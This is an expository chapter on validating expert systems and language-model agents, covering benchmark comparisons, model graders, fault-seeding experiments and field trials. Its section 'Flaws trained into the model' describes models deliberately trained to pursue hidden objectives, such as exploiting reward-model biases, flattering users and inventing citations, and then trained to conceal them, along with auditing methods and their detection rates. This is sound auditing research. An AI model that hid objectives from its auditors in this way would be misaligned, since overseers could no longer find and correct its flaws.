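DXplain, an expert system from Massachusetts General Hospital that dates from the 1980s and is still in use, ranks possible diagnoses using more than 2,680 disease profiles. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared it with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases that, as far as they could tell, had never been published. Each system could list up to 25 diagnoses.

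With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 cases (72%), GPT-4 in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). None of these differences was statistically significant. The systems often missed different cases. DXplain found 7 of the 12 diagnoses that GPT-4 missed, which suggests that a doctor could benefit from using both.

DXplain had more human help than the language models. The models received the text of each case, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. So three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team translated the findings that at least two physicians had marked into DXplain's terms. None of them knew the diagnosis, which avoids the weakness in the INTERNIST-I test. When the team entered only the findings that the physicians considered relevant, which is how doctors normally use DXplain, DXplain found 23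 diagnoses, the same number as GPT-4.

DXplain's own laboratory ran the study, and the language models date from March 2024. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are weak evidence of which kind of system is better now. The study is more useful as an example of method. It used unpublished cases, blinded data entry, and diagnoses confirmed by tests, follow-up or autopsy.

### Models as graders

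Some of MYCIN's judges took a year to return their forms. A language model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, so developers increasingly use models as judges. Researchers usually check a model's grades by comparing them with human grades.

The comparison is easiest when the grader only has to check an answer against a known correct one. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether a list of diagnoses contained the right one, and its verdicts matched physicians' on 86% of 1,467 lists. A 14% error rate could still affect a close comparison, such as the one between CaBot, which scored 81% on their benchmark's text tasks, and the model it was built on, which scored 76%. Only some of those tasks used this grader. Errors that affect both systems equally would mostly cancel out, but errors that depend on how an answer is worded might not.

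Grading quality is harder, partly because the humans disagree. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians judge whether a model's answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The MYCIN judges' rate was much higher, at 40.9%, but HealthBench's physicians said yes 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Correcting for that gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

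The pattern is similar to what Letsinger found. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing a few harsh graders would therefore barely reduce this variation. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad answers and split over those in between.

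One cause of disagreement seems avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case had missing context or ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing details should help only a little, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

The model grader on HealthBench agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for one physician but not for a panel. A panel can outvote one member's mistake, but repeated runs of the same model may all make the same mistake.

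### When the system is better than its judges

A simple calculation shows what noisy judges do to a very good system. Suppose every prescription is either acceptable or not, and each judge recognises which with probability a, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

For MYCIN's judges, agreement was 0.591, which gives a ≈ 0.71. If a prescriber's treatments are truly acceptable a fraction s of the time, the expected approval is:

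approval = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Under these assumptions, a perfect prescriber would get only 71% approval, and one who was right 85% of the time would get 65%, the same as MYCIN. A real difference of 15 percentage points would therefore appear as a difference of about six. The assumptions are crude, since specialists with similar training make similar mistakes and some patients have several reasonable treatments. But if the assumptions are even roughly right, no prescriber could have reached the team's original target of 90% approval.

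The problem gets worse as systems improve. Judges who are less accurate than the system will mark some of its best answers as errors, and they may prefer a weaker answer because it is better written or closer to their own habits. If CaBot is better at diagnosis than the residents who rated it, their ratings can't show by how much.

Evaluators can judge answers more accurately when the correct one becomes known later. A physician who could not have made a diagnosis can still recognise the correct one after the biopsy. In a comparison of second opinions on emergency patients, the final diagnosis can settle a disagreement that the experts could not. Evaluators can also check an agent's sales forecast once the sales figures are available, or its software repair by running the program.

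Human baselines are still useful for deciding whether to replace existing practice. A hospital considering MYCIN would want to know that the treatment the study's ten patients actually received got 57.5% approval. But matching people does not make a system safe. Four of the eight physicians in the study, counting the patients' own doctors as one, missed a treatable infection at least once, so a program could equal most of them and still fail a minimum competency requirement.

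The shop from the earlier sections could use a blind comparison to check how often its agent misleads customers. It would mix the agent's conversations with some by its staff, remove the names and typing times, and ask outsiders to rate them all. If the two groups get the same score, the agent may be as honest as the staff, or the raters may have missed the same kinds of omissions in both. In the case of the jacket whose return period ended that night, the raters couldn't find the problem from the conversation alone and would also need the order record.

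## Experiments that plant faults to test the validation methods

To find out how many misleading conversations its raters miss, the shop could slip in some that it knows to be misleading and count how many the raters catch. Software engineers call this fault seeding. They plant known errors in a program, apply a checking method, and measure the share it finds:

detection rate = planted faults found / planted faults

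A team can also use the detection rate to estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose it plants 20 errors in a rule base, and its checks find 15 of them along with 6 genuine errors. The detection rate is 75%, so the rule base probably had about 6/0.75 = 8 genuine errors, two of which the checks missed. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and that assumption is the technique's main weakness.

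Most earlier evidence for validation methods came from running them on a finished system and seeing what they found, as with COVER's anomaly counts. Such a trial can't show what a method missed, because nobody knows how many errors the system has. In the 1990s, three groups planted faults in expert systems so that they could check which ones a method missed.

### Minnesota: one fault at a time

*Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, by Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota, compared static checks with structural and functional tests on MAPS, a 41-rule system that diagnosed problems in chip manufacturing. MAPS followed the reasoning of an expert with 12 years' experience and had outperformed another who had seven years' experience.

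Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe the procedure. The researchers introduced one fault at a time, at different stages of development from the specification to the finished code, and applied each method to the result. If the method exposed a failure, the fault counted as "killed". If not, it was still "live". Preece gives the share of faults that each type of method found:

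| Method | Faults planted in the specification | In the design | In the implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structural tests | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Functional tests | 75% | 92% | 62% |

In a later summary, the Minnesota group gave no percentages to compare with these, but also reported that functional tests detected more faults from the early stages than from the implementation. Tsai and colleagues also note that one early fault can cause many faults in the final program. That may be why the static checks did best on specification faults, since each one gave the checks several chances to detect it.

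The comparison was unfair to static checking, which looks almost worthless in the table. MAPS was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with an industrial system. The static tool could only compare pairs of rules, so it would have missed any contradiction that depends on a chain of rules. The study also did not report which faults more than one method found, so readers can't tell whether the static checks found any faults that the tests missed.

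One of the Minnesota researchers later used a simulation to study how to choose test cases. In *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems*, Zualkernan and Lin invented groups of inputs, gave each group a failure rate, and compared ways of sampling from them. Taking the same number of cases from every group exposed no more failures than picking cases at random. They applied the comparison to the choice of meningitis patients for MYCIN's blind trial, which included at least one case of each of four types. With only four patients, including every type would have raised the chance of seeing at least one failure by just 2% to 7%.

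### SAIC: people with and without a tool

The second experiment was a three-day test of 20 people from nuclear utilities, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a university and contractors. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an American contractor, ran it for the Commission and the electricity industry's research institute, and describes it in *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*. The participants examined two real nuclear systems, one that tracked emergency procedures at a boiling water reactor and one that assessed safety at a pressurised water reactor.

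Ten people worked on each system, all using the same sequence of four methods for either tracing requirements to the rules or inspecting the rules directly. Half worked by hand, and the other half also received the results of an automated checker. According to Preece, the groups with a checker found almost twice as many planted faults in 18% less time and reported half as many faults that did not exist.

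Groups with VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the faults, and groups with MetaCheck found 69%. If these rates were "almost twice" the rate for people working by hand, the figures imply that those people found roughly a third. That is a poor result for manual inspection, which Preece says developers of business systems used more than any other method.

MetaCheck was not a working program. The researchers simulated the output of a better checker that had extra engineering information about the two systems, so its 69% is a forecast of what such a tool might achieve. Each combination of system and working method also had only five people, so one or two good inspectors could have shifted the result.

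Of the three trials, only SAIC's measured false alarms. They matter because someone has to investigate each one, and a team that has investigated many may start to ignore the checker.

### Savoie: three tools on a satellite's batteries

*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, describes the most informative experiment, which was done at the University of Savoie in France. It used GIBUS, a 207-rule system built for the European Space Agency to monitor satellite batteries. These batteries power a satellite while it passes through the Earth's shadow, and discharging them too far can produce hydrogen and destroy the spacecraft.

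People experienced in debugging expert systems independently prepared three sets of about 25 faults, without considering what the tools could detect, to make three faulty versions of GIBUS. The researchers ran a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a test generator on each version. The generator's largest set of cases was meant to run 46% of the rules. A fault counted as found only if the researchers could also locate it and propose a correction.

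The tools together found 61.5%, 84.6% and 68% of the faults in the three versions, or 55 of 77 overall. The results depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Type of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | Consistency checker | Tests | Completeness checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong attribute value | 14 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
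| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **77** | **55** | **30** | **25** | **26** |

The methods almost always missed wrong numbers in rules. A rule that raises an alarm at the wrong temperature does not contradict other rules or leave a gap, so neither static checker could detect it. Tests could have caught more of these faults, but the generator picked values at random instead of targeting the rules' thresholds.

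The consistency checker needed about 16 minutes of computer time per version and two hours of human analysis. The completeness checker ran in a second, but its reports often pointed to places far from the fault, so the analysis took four hours. Testing took about two days of computer time and two days of human work. Tests that ran more rules did not always find more faults. In one version, the largest set of tests found fewer faults than the middle-sized set, and the researchers could not explain why.

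The researchers used the original GIBUS as the gold standard, which gave the tools an advantage they would not have in a real project. The researchers dismissed any anomaly that the consistency checker reported in both the original and a faulty version. They could also spot numerical differences too small for an expert to notice. But they had no battery expert to help interpret the results, and they used only some of the consistency checker's functions.

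### How much a second method adds

Preece and colleagues concluded that the tools were highly complementary and recommended using all three. Preece's later review supports this by reporting that less than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. The tables in the original study show a larger overlap of 24 out of 55 faults (44%).

The recommendation survives the correction. The best single tool found 39% of the planted faults, and the three together found 71%. If three methods find faults independently, with detection rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, the share that at least one of them finds is:

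1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.61 × 0.68 × 0.66 ≈ 0.73

Three unrelated methods would together have found 56 faults, and the tools found 55, so they complemented each other about as well as unrelated methods would. Dropping the consistency checker would have lost 8 faults, and dropping the tests would have lost 10. Dropping the completeness checker, the crudest of the three tools, would have lost 13, because it was the only one that detected missing rules.

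A team with no planted faults could try to estimate how many errors its system has from the overlap between two validation methods. If one method finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *m* errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. This formula can be checked against the Savoie results, where the true total was 77. The consistency checker found 30 faults and the tests found 25, with 13 in common, which gives an estimate of 30 × 25/13 ≈ 58. The completeness checker found 26 faults, only 4 of which the tests also found, which gives 25 × 26/4 ≈ 163. The formula assumes that the two methods are independent. It underestimates the total when both are good at finding the same kinds of error, and overestimates it when each specialises in errors the other misses.

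### Why the three results don't add up to one

Preece considered it almost impossible to combine the three studies' results into, for example, an average percentage of errors that static checking finds. The systems ranged from a toy to a real application too large to test exhaustively, each study used a different static checker, and the types of planted fault differed slightly. The results also measure different things. In the Minnesota study a method succeeded if it exposed a failure, while in the Savoie study the researchers had to trace the failure to its cause. SAIC's percentages depend on the participants' skill as well as the tools.

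Planted faults may also not resemble real ones. The Savoie researchers replied that they had chosen types of fault that COVER had already found in other people's systems. This makes each type plausible but doesn't justify how many of each they planted. The tools found 1 of the 10 wrong numbers and 54 (81%) of the other 67 faults. If half the faults had been wrong numbers, the overall detection rate would have been about 45% instead of 71%. Wrong numbers might well be that common in a rule base like MYCIN's, where the rules carry certainty factors.

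A planted fault is also a change to a version that everyone treats as correct. If the battery experts had misunderstood how the batteries age, every version of GIBUS would have contained the same mistake, and no tool could have been credited with finding it. Some of the worst errors in real systems are like this, such as the assumption in NASA's jet backpack program that a pilot would give only one command at a time. The faults that Minnesota planted in the specification came closest to imitating such errors.

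Preece's remedy was to base planted faults on records of errors from real projects. These records were hard to get, partly because developers did not want to publicize their failures. The three studies are therefore better evidence of which kinds of fault each method misses than of how many errors it would find in a particular system.

### Planting faults around a language model

People write an agent's instructions, tools and permission checks, so a developer can plant faults in them, as in the expert system experiments. The shop could raise the refund limit in its checking code from $500 to $5,000, delete the instruction about return periods, or make the order tool return another customer's record. It would then run its 144 scenarios on each altered copy. If the scenarios still pass with the higher limit, none of them tests the limit. As in ordinary testing, each scenario needs several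 runs, with and without the fault.

Seeding can also correct the calculation of how many conversations the shop must read. If raters catch a misleading conversation with probability d, a clean result on n conversations has probability (1 − dp)ⁿ, where p is the true rate of misleading conversations. The 95% upper bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(dn)

Suppose the shop plants 40 misleading conversations and the raters catch 30. Then d is 0.75, and the shop must read 4,000 clean conversations, instead of 3,000, to support its target of one in a thousand. If the raters catch only 10, it must read 12,000. The planted conversations should include omissions like the one about the jacket, because if they are all blatant lies, the shop will greatly overestimate the raters' ability to catch misleading conversations.

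### Flaws trained into the model

Researchers have to train a flaw into a model's weights because they can't plant one by editing a line. They then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment of this type by Marks and colleagues in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then audited the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal calculations and searching its training data. The paper reports that several teams identified the objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the one team without access to the data failed. A single failure is weak evidence, but it makes sense because training data is the nearest thing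 a model has to a rule base that people can read.

Estimating a detection rate takes more than one model with one flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 flawed models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model. The models often confessed when questioned, so the researchers then trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

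The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
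| Many prompts asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words were already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal calculations | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or alter a model's internal calculations helped on some models, but none matched the best methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

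Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit, because the auditor didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The Savoie researchers had a similar problem with their completeness checker, which ran in a second but produced output that took half a day to interpret.

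These results also support combining methods. With chat alone, the auditor found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Petri has a lower overall score than plain chat, but an auditor who left it out would miss much of the deference.

Some features of the test raise the auditor's success rate. With ten guesses, a list of common flaws such as flattery will sometimes be right by luck, and the researchers had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models. Every model also had a flaw, so the success rates do not measure how often the auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. SAIC measured false alarms in the 1990s, and audits of language models need the same measurement, which would require including some models with no planted flaw. However, Haiku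 4.5 is a small model and well behind the best current ones, so a newer auditor would probably find more flaws.

### A stronger objection

The objection that planted faults are unrealistic is more serious for language models than it was for expert systems. A checker treats a missing condition in a rule base the same way whether an engineer left it out by accident or a researcher did so on purpose. In a neural network, however, how a behaviour arose affects how easily an auditor can find it.

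AuditBench shows this because it planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models that had learned from documents. The overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models that had learned from demonstrations. The planting method therefore changed the detection rate by a factor of almost three, and neither method closely resembles how a flaw would develop by accident over long training. Researchers also have few confirmed examples of naturally hidden objectives to imitate, whereas builders of expert systems had plenty of ordinary bugs.

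The error could go in either direction. A natural flaw might be easier to find than a planted one, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. It might also be harder to find, because these planted behaviours came from brief extra training on a single theme, which can leave obvious traces.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit's detection rate is d, the remaining chance is:

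0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

The chance falls to about 4% if d is 85%, but only to about 15% if d is 31%. The developer can't tell which figure applies without knowing which planted models the real flaw would resemble, so the cautious choice is to use the detection rate from the hardest set. Comparisons between tools also depend on the planted models. The best tool's large advantage came mostly from the models trained on documents, and it nearly disappeared on those trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confessing.

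## Field trials and use after release

Test suites, blind comparisons and planted faults all examine a system without its intended users. In a field trial, real users work with the system on real cases, so the trial can show whether they enter the right information, follow good advice, resist bad advice and get better results.

### Nine stages from design to release

In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's developers divide the life of an expert system into nine stages:

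1. Design, with a statement of long-range goals
2. A prototype that shows the idea is feasible
3. Refinement with informal test cases
4. A structured evaluation of performance
5. A structured evaluation of whether users accept the system
6. An extended field test in one setting
7. Follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale
8. Changes that allow wide distribution
9. General release, with firm plans for maintenance

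The order of the stages helps locate the cause of a failure. If a system gives expert advice at stage 4 and users reject it at stage 5, the cause is probably the system's questions, explanations or hardware. The chapter also recommends that designers state at stage 1 how they will measure success, and notes that they often ignore the issue.

According to the chapter, stage 3 "is as far as many systems ever get". Its only main examples of systems that reached stage 4 are MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, and it says that essentially no system had been through a formal stage 5. The chapter gives no count, so these statements reflect the developers' impression of their field in the early 1980s.

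MYCIN stopped after stage 4. It scored well in the blind trial, but that trial could not show that few doctors would put up with so much typing. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, adds that programs of this kind "patronised their users". They controlled the conversation and then delivered a verdict. More accurate rules would not have solved either problem. Later designers preferred programs that read the patient's record and offered advice when it was useful.

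### Abdominal pain in eight hospitals

One of the largest trials of the period tested a program that was not strictly an expert system. F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds wrote it to diagnose acute abdominal pain, and it used statistics from 6,000 past patients in place of rules. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

P(disease given findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 given disease) × P(finding 2 given disease) × …

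A disease scores highly if it is common and often causes the patient's symptoms. The program's knowledge came from data, so in that respect it is closer to a language model than MYCIN was.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients at eight centres. The trial compared 4,075 cases from before the program was introduced with 12,662 from afterwards.

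| Measure | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis was correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a condition that needed emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Appendix had burst before surgery (appendicitis patients only) | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| A decision delayed necessary surgery or endangered the patient's life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
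| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other differences were statistically significant. A test suite would have measured only the program's accuracy, which was 68.2% on the 5,739 cases where the researchers could check it, and could not have shown that fewer patients reached surgery with a burst appendix.

The dispute is over what caused the improvement, because the doctors also received structured forms for recording symptoms, and some received feedback on their past diagnoses. In four hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different combinations of forms, computers and feedback. Forms alone raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding computers raised it by about 8 more, to 64.8%. In the groups that also received feedback, average accuracy was at least 68% at every hospital.

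Part of the gain may have come simply from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. The study counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of cases in which the first doctor gave none fell from 14% to 2%. This drop could account for up to 12 of the 20 percentage points by which the first doctors' accuracy rose.

Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, reviewed the research and criticised it for poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. Sutton judged the program less accurate than clinicians, credited much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on forms and feedback. Even *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, a favourable account drawing on studies of nearly 100,000 patients, attributes the benefit mostly to a constant stimulus towards "doing it right".

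The 1986 figures don't support the view that the computer contributed nothing. But they don show how much of its 8 points came from the calculation and how much from the extra attention, because research assistants, not doctors, ran the program in about 30% of the cases where doctors were meant to use it. Sutton's comparison with clinicians also depends on which clinicians are included. The program's 68% was below the surgical teams' 74% but slightly above the 65% of the junior doctors who saw patients first, though these figures cover different sets of cases.

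According to Sutton, hospitals made little use of the program by 1989. Moving it to another site also took more than copying the software. In a commentary on the Leeds group's original study of 304 patients, Hasman notes that clinicians elsewhere understood some of the terms differently and needed training.

Trials of language model agents can use the same comparison with forms alone. If a shop gives some staff an agent that asks for the order date, the delivery status and the reason for a refund, it should give other staff a printed list of the same questions. Otherwise the shop may pay for a model when a checklist would have achieved most of the improvement.

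### A chest-pain adviser and a shortage of beds

ACORN, short for "Admit to the CCU Or Not", helped senior nurses at Westminster Hospital in London decide which patients with chest pain needed the cardiac care unit. It combined rules with probabilities. Audits had found that the hospital mistakenly sent home 38% of emergency patients with acute heart disease, and that the rest waited a median of 115 minutes for admission to the unit.

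*Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, a register of medical programs, describes a randomised trial of ACORN on 150 patients in 1987. The rate of missed cases fell to 20% both among patients whose nurses used ACORN and in the control group. In a simple before-and-after study, ACORN would have appeared to nearly halve the rate of missed cases.

The register gives two explanations. Staff may have learned from ACORN and applied the lesson to the control patients, in which case the program worked but the trial failed to detect the benefit. Or staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect), in which case ACORN may have done nothing. A trial can reduce the first problem by randomising whole departments or weeks instead of patients, but it then needs many more patients. The second problem also affects before-and-after comparisons like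 the one in the abdominal-pain study. Adams and colleagues argued that they had corrected for it in four hospitals by introducing the changes at different times.

Wyatt, who worked on ACORN, later explained that the delays and errors came largely from a shortage of beds in the cardiac care unit, so better advice hardly helped. Testing ACORN's advice could not have revealed this shortage. A revised version of ACORN appeared to cut the median wait by 20 minutes, but that study had no control group.

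The hospital kept ACORN in routine use until 1990. That year its 15 users said they consulted it for 77% of eligible patients, but only 23% of those patients' records contained clear evidence of use. Some consultations may have left no clear evidence in the records, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. With about 750 eligible patients a year, that is roughly 175 to 580 consultations.

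ACORN's disappointing result was not unusual for a diagnostic program. Wyatt cites a 1998 review of randomised trials in which 33 of 45 systems that advised on treatment or prevention improved clinical practice, compared with one of five that advised on diagnosis. Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is plausible because doctors often know the diagnosis already and need help deciding what to do next.

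### An unreliable aid that still helped

Principal Investigator-in-a-box, or [PI], was a rule-based program that helped astronauts run experiments outside their own field. The first version flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993. The crew liked it, but nobody recorded whether its advice was correct.

A later version checked the signals from electrodes that recorded astronauts' sleep. It showed a green, yellow or red light beside each signal and suggested steps for fixing problems. *Reliability Evaluation of an Expert System Diagnostic Aid* (Atamer, 2001) tested it on the ground with 30 MIT students in place of astronauts. An assistant created a fault, such as a loose electrode on a volunteer's head, or sometimes changed nothing. The student then had three minutes to work out what, if anything, was wrong. Each student did 13 trials with [PI] on one day and 13 without it on another.

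Students ran out of time on 9 faults with [PI] and 25 without it. But the aid did not make their first assessment of the signals more accurate. At that point, the lights alone were right only about 60% of the time, less often than the students. [PI] probably helped because it listed what to check next. On the second day, students using it took about half as long on each troubleshooting question.

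Students' accuracy rose as the lights became more reliable, but levelled off once about 40% of the red-light time was on the faulty signal. Students who spent their first day without [PI] seemed to do worse with it when the lights were unreliable, though this trend was not statistically significant. The experiment also could not separate the effect of order from the effect of practice. Atamer recommended adding two more groups, one with [PI] on both days and one without it on both.

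This was a laboratory study, but it measured how the person and program performed together, which a test of the lights alone could not do. Together they can perform better than either does alone or, as later studies of language models found, worse than the program alone.

### Keeping a released system alive

The results of a field trial apply only to the version tested. XCON, originally called R1, had to change whenever Digital changed its computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make these changes easier.

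What a rule does in a large expert system depends on which other rules are present, so Wyatt calls the idea that rules are independent "the myth of modularity". According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team meant each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge that people could modify without touching the others.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. Gill found that this usually happened because users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Technical or economic failure was generally not the reason.

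Gill's result counts against the idea that most expert systems disappeared because they gave bad advice, but it does not show that their advice was good. A system could meet its owner's technical objectives without anyone measuring its errors in use, and a catalogue of commercial applications probably over-represented systems that companies were proud of.

In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nokia engineers Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) look closely at eight of their own systems from the late 1980s. One system for designing radio circuits was easy to prototype, but its design rules were hard to keep up to date, and its graphical interface stayed in use longer than the rules did. Users of a project planner mostly ignored its automatic scheduling and moved the tasks by hand. DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges much as XCON configured computers, handled several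 hundred deliveries. Its users mainly copied an earlier configuration and edited it, and Nokia dropped the system when that part of the business shrank.

A language model agent needs less daily maintenance than XCON did, because it can read an updated product list without anyone rewriting a rule. But the model's supplier may replace or withdraw it, and a trial as long as the two-year test period in the abdominal-pain study would outlast many models. A company can instead keep the trial going on a small scale by sending a small random share of cases to people and comparing their results with the agent's after every change.

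### When people use a language model's advice

The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health has run one of the largest field studies of a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without access to AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model, across 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics. The tool checked the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician made every decision.

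Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients seen with and without the tool did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI staff took part in the study. The reviewers worked from clinical notes, so better notes may explain some of the improvement, as they may have in the abdominal-pain trial. Penda had to coach clinicians and monitor how they used the tool before it had its full effect. Unlike MYCIN, AI Consult did not require clinicians to type the case into a separate program.

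Other trials found that people gained little from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians were randomly assigned to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 92%.

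Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details and did not always adopt the models' correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems, which is a strong reason to run trials with real users.

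Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. A newer model may ask better questions, but the outcome still depends on what the user tells it and does next.

Users are also poor judges of whether they benefit. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. They took 19% longer with the tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. ACORN's users also gave accounts of their experience that the records did not support. AI tools have improved greatly since the trial. When METR tried to repeat it, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

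### When nobody stands between advice and action

An agent that issues refunds or prescriptions itself removes the user's mistakes and the user's protection together. Let e be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and r the chance that the reviewer replaces a right decision with a wrong one. With the reviewer, the error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

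Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions and spoils 10% of the right ones. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, the reviewer cuts the error rate to 22%. If the system is wrong only 10% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to 14%. A reviewer who once reduced errors can therefore start to increase them as the system improves.

This calculation treats all errors as equal. A reviewer who makes some harmless decisions worse but catches most fatal doses is still useful, and the minimum competency requirement may depend on having such a reviewer. MYCIN was never used on the wards, so its mistakes could not hurt anyone there, but an agent with permission to act will also carry out its bad decisions.

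Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) was a small field trial of an agent. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing products, setting prices and dealing with customers by message, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it told some people to pay into an account that did not exist. Testing its arithmetic would not have shown how persistently customers would bargain.

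In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer models had better tools and had to follow set procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The business did much better, though people could still talk the agent into bad deals. Since the models, tools and procedures all changed, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. The same problem arose with the forms and computers in the abdominal-pain study. Anthropic was testing its own model, and neither phase had a human shopkeeper for comparison.

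In January 2026 Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system could issue renewals in that class without prior review. If all 250 are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can be fatal at the wrong dose. The bound holds only if the physicians notice every error and later patients resemble those in the first 250 renewals.

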